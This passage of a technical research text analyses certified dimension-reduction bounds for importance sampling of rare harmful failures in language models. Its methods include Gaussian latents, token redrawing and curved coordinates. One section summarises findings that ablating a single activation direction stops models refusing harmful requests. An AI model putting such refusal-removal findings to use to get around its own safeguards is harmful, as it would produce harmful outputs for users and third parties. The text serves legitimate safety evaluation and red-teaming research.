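H is an average over failures, so the tester has to find failures before estimating it. Zahm and colleagues' guarantee for the estimated eigenvalues assumes independent samples from the whole target distribution, which here means all failures in their correct proportions. But the plate algorithm uses weighted samples from its current proposal. If those samples miss a kind of failure, the estimate of H will not include the gradients from those failures.

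The computed bound can be far too low when the failures found so far miss some of the ways to fail. Suppose failure occurs when x₁ > 3.5 or x₂ > 3.5, and every failure found so far comes from x₁. All the gradients then point along x₁, so the computed bound for keeping only that direction is zero. But half of all failures come from x₂ and occur at ordinary values of x₁, where the failure probability is only about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. The true divergence is about 4.2, more than 400 times the tolerance.

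Drawing more samples from the same proposal would rarely correct this. A certificate based on H covers only errors from discarding directions among known failures.

### How many directions govern refusal

The bound helps only if the eigenvalues fall quickly. The best-known evidence that they might do so in language models comes from research on refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found that, in 13 open chat models, removing one direction from a model's activations largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones. Angell and colleagues use this refusal direction to build their steered proposals for harmful requests.

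Later, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) used gradients to search for refusal directions. It found several that work independently, as well as multi-dimensional cones of directions that all control refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that models represent a request's harmfulness along a different direction from the one that makes them refuse.

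These results are compatible, because one direction can be enough to change behaviour even if others also affect it. The method for finding the direction also returns one vector however many directions matter, because it takes the difference between the average activations on two sets of examples, such as harmful and harmless requests.

A Gaussian calculation shows what this leaves out. If the activations were standard Gaussian variables, the average gradient of the log-indicator over failures would equal the mean m of the failures, and

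H = m mᵀ + the covariance of the gradients

The difference between the averages corresponds to m, so it captures only the first term. The bound also depends on the covariance, which is large if different harmful requests get past the model's refusals in different ways.

The tolerance is also very strict for a space of this size. With 4,096 activations and one direction kept, the other 4,095 eigenvalues must average less than 5 × 10⁻⁶. A step of one standard deviation along a typical discarded direction could change the log-indicator by about 0.002. For a flat boundary at four standard deviations with s = 0.1, H has a total slope of about 50. If one direction accounted for 99% of that total, the rest would still give a bound of 0.25, which is 25 times the tolerance.

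So a single refusal direction is good evidence that a one-parameter proposal will produce harmful answers more often, but weak evidence that it will cover the full range of them, and the later findings weaken that evidence further.

For single-token failures, if we ignore the normalisation step before the logits, the gradient of Parulekar and Liu's margin depends only on which other token has the highest logit. H then has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as there are tokens competing with the target near the boundary. Three directions would be enough for a target with three competing tokens, but a target with hundreds might need hundreds. Parulekar and Liu keep all 512 coordinates, so their results don't show which case is typical.

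### What a valid bound leaves out

Even on the plate, where the conditions hold, the bound does not include the Gaussian's misfit within the kept directions. That misfit can be much larger than the tolerance of 0.01. On the flat benchmark, it is about 0.37 even for the best Gaussian.

KL divergence is also the wrong measure for the variance of the final estimate. That variance depends on the χ² divergence, since

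N × CV² = χ²(q⋆‖q)

*Principal feature detection via ϕ-Sobolev inequalities* (Li, Marzouk and Zahm, 2023) extends the bound to a family of divergences indexed by α. KL divergence is the case α = 1, and χ² divergence is, up to a constant factor, the case α = 2. The extended bounds hold only for 0 < α ≤ 1, so they don't cover χ², which determines the variance of the importance sampling estimate.

The KL divergence can be small even when the variance is large. Suppose the kept coordinates determine failure exactly, except that 0.08% of failures occur where those coordinates imply a failure probability of only 10⁻⁵. The KL divergence is about 0.009, which meets the tolerance. But the number of samples times the squared coefficient of variation (N × CV²) is about 80, so a CV of 10% takes about 8,000 samples instead of a handful. Most smaller runs would miss those failures, but their estimates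 would be only 0.08% too low, an error too small to matter to most testers. The KL bound is therefore a reasonable guide to the error of a typical run, even though it is a poor guide to the variance.

### Changing coordinates to remove heavy tails

Heavy tails are the easiest obstacle to repair. Cui, Tong and Zahm (2022), in *Prior normalization for certified likelihood-informed subspace detection of Bayesian inverse problems*, transform a heavy-tailed distribution into a Gaussian one and apply the bound in the new coordinates. For independent coordinates, the map takes each Gaussian value z to the value with the same percentile:

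x = F⁻¹(Φ(z))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian and F is that of the original coordinate.

Parulekar and Liu's fitted distribution has independent Student-t coordinates with five degrees of freedom, so this map applies to it directly. The map sends z = 4 to about x = 12.3. A small step in z moves x by about the same amount near the centre, but by more than ten times as much at z = 4. Slopes in the new coordinates grow by the same factor, so a failure that far out can count about 100 times as much in H.

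H is finite if the log-indicator has a bounded slope in the original coordinates and the Student-t distribution has more than two degrees of freedom. H can be infinite for a Cauchy distribution, which is a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom.

When the coordinates depend on each other, Cui and colleagues suggest transforming them one at a time, each conditional on those before it. This requires knowing all the conditional distributions. They also assume a density that is positive everywhere, and warn that without one the transformation may not exist or may not be smooth. Activations that are isolated points have no such density, so the certificate would apply to a distribution fitted to them. The tester would still have to show that this distribution is accurate far out in the tails.

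A tester could also settle for a bound on the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. This guarantee is weaker, but Li, Marzouk and Zahm need only a Poincaré inequality to prove it. Some distributions with exponential tails satisfy that inequality but not the logarithmic Sobolev inequality. The best directions are still the leading eigenvectors of H. The Hellinger distance stays small if the proposal misses a small share of the failures, so the bound suits a tester who can accept an estimate that is 1% too low. However, the Poincaré inequality still excludes Student-t tails and isolated points.

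### Continuous latents that write real prompts

For rare harms in language models, the most promising repair is to make the random inputs continuous by design. Li and colleagues point out that the stronger inequality also holds for a Gaussian transformed by a Lipschitz function, meaning one with a limited slope. This covers a generator that turns Gaussian latents into soft prompts. It can't cover a generator that turns each latent directly into text, because a continuous function can't jump from one string of tokens to another. RareTrap makes such jumps because it rounds each point to the nearest token.

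The jumps disappear if the generator samples its tokens. Let z be a vector of standard Gaussian latents, and let a language model draw a prompt with token probabilities that depend smoothly on z. The model under test then answers the prompt. Let m(z) be the chance that this ends in failure. It is an average of query risk over the prompts that z can produce:

m(z) = Σ P(prompt | z) × query risk of the prompt

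This function is already smooth, so it can replace Iₛ and there is no s to shrink. Differentiating it and dividing by m(z) gives

∇ ln m(z) = average of ∇ ln P(prompt | z) over the failures produced at z

Computing the right-hand side of the bound requires gradients only from the generator, which the tester controls. The model under test can therefore be a commercial one whose token probabilities are private, and the judge's output can be a simple yes or no.

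One failing prompt per latent vector is enough for a valid bound. Using its gradient in place of the average gradient adds, on average, the covariance of the gradients to the outer product. The resulting matrix is therefore at least as large as H in every direction, so half the sum of its discarded eigenvalues is still an upper bound, apart from sampling error.

With Gaussian latents, a smooth generator and gradients of finite mean square, the bound therefore holds. It also avoids the choice between unreal soft prompts and missing gradients. But it certifies less than it seems to. The full divergence from the ideal proposal is

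average of ln(1/m(z)) over failures + the divergence that the bound limits

If the latents had no influence on failure, H would be zero and the certificate would be perfect, but the method would reduce to plain sampling. If no latent vector has a failure rate above 1%, the first term is at least ln 100, or 4.6, however many directions the tester keeps. The method needs a generator whose latents nearly determine whether a conversation fails, and nobody has shown that one exists for rare harms.

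The search still needs some initial failures to start from. It also estimates the failure rate on the generator's prompts, and the tester can't reweight that estimate to real traffic without a formula for the probability of each deployment prompt.

### Redrawing tokens instead of taking gradients

When the tokens are independent under the nominal distribution, as in Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the error can be bounded without gradients or smoothing. The bound uses the subadditivity of entropy, a discrete relative of the Sobolev inequality. Entropy here measures how uneven a function is, and for independent variables it is at most the sum of the function's average entropy in each variable separately.

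The tester keeps some positions in the prompt and leaves the others nominal. For a failing prompt x, let θᵢ(x) be the chance that it still fails after the tester redraws the token at position i. Then

KL(q⋆‖q̄) ≤ Σ average of ln(1/θᵢ(x)) over failures, summed over the discarded positions

where q̄ is the best proposal that changes only the kept positions. This applies to the real event and needs only a yes-or-no verdict. A position that never affects failure has θᵢ = 1 and adds nothing.

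In the example where the averaged gradient did not work, the model fails when its last two hexadecimal characters match. Redrawing either character leaves a match one time in 16. The bound is zero if the tester keeps both positions and ln 16, or about 2.8, if the tester keeps only one. In the second case, the bound equals the true divergence.

The check takes a fairly large number of samples. For a 40-token prompt with two positions kept, a total of 0.01 allows each of the 38 discarded positions about 0.00026. Showing that a position is within this limit would take at least about 11,000 redraws of failing prompts, all of which still fail. Keeping only a few positions can also leave many parameters. Two positions have 256 possible combinations of hexadecimal characters, but 2.3 billion with the full vocabulary of 48,262 tokens.

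The bound assumes that tokens are independent, which is false for real prompts. In a language with only two sentences, "yes yes" and "no no", redrawing one word while keeping the other never changes the sentence. Every θᵢ is therefore 1 even if only "yes yes" causes failure, and the formula gives zero when the true divergence is ln 2. Versions for dependent tokens need an extra constant that measures how strongly the words constrain each other. A useful certificate would need either a reasonable limit on that constant for natural text or a scheme that redraws whole phrases at once.

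For Gaussian latents, the failing samples alone also give a lower limit on the divergence, with no gradients. Li and colleagues' stronger inequality has a reverse form:

KL ≥ ½ E‖z‖² − k/2 − ½ ln det Cov(z)

Here z is the k discarded coordinates, and the averages are over failures. Unlike the lower bound based on the mean alone, this bound detects a direction in which only the spread of failures changes. In the plate paper's curved benchmark with κ = 5, the variance along x₁ − x₂ falls to about 0.045, and the bound gives a loss of at least 1.07 for discarding that direction. A tester can use the bound to reject a subspace but not to certify one. Gradient-free engineering methods that fit a polynomial or another approximation to the model's output need a graded score, so they also don't work with a yes-or-no judge.

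### Curved coordinates

Sometimes failure depends on few features but not on few straight directions. The curved benchmark needs two directions, yet a single curved coordinate describes it. Let u be the scaled sum of the inputs and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Failure occurs when

u − (κ/2)v² ≥ 4

so the left-hand side alone determines whether the system fails.

Li, Marzouk and Zahm extend their theory to nonlinear features by applying a smooth, invertible change of coordinates and then choosing directions as before. They call the extension preliminary. *Surrogate to Poincaré inequalities on manifolds for dimension reduction* (2025) also concerns nonlinear features and uses a substitute for the Poincaré inequality.

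A curved change of coordinates makes sampling harder than a rotation does, because the discarded coordinates then generally depend on the kept one, and the tester has to sample them conditionally. The inequality must also hold for the new coordinates, with a constant the tester can calculate.

Applying the theory to a language model would require finding a suitable change of coordinates. A neural network could learn one from failing and harmless examples, as *SCARCE* does when it reduces a judge's 4,096 activations to 64 numbers. But that reduction is not invertible, so this theory does not cover it. The network also can learn only from the kinds of failure in its training examples.
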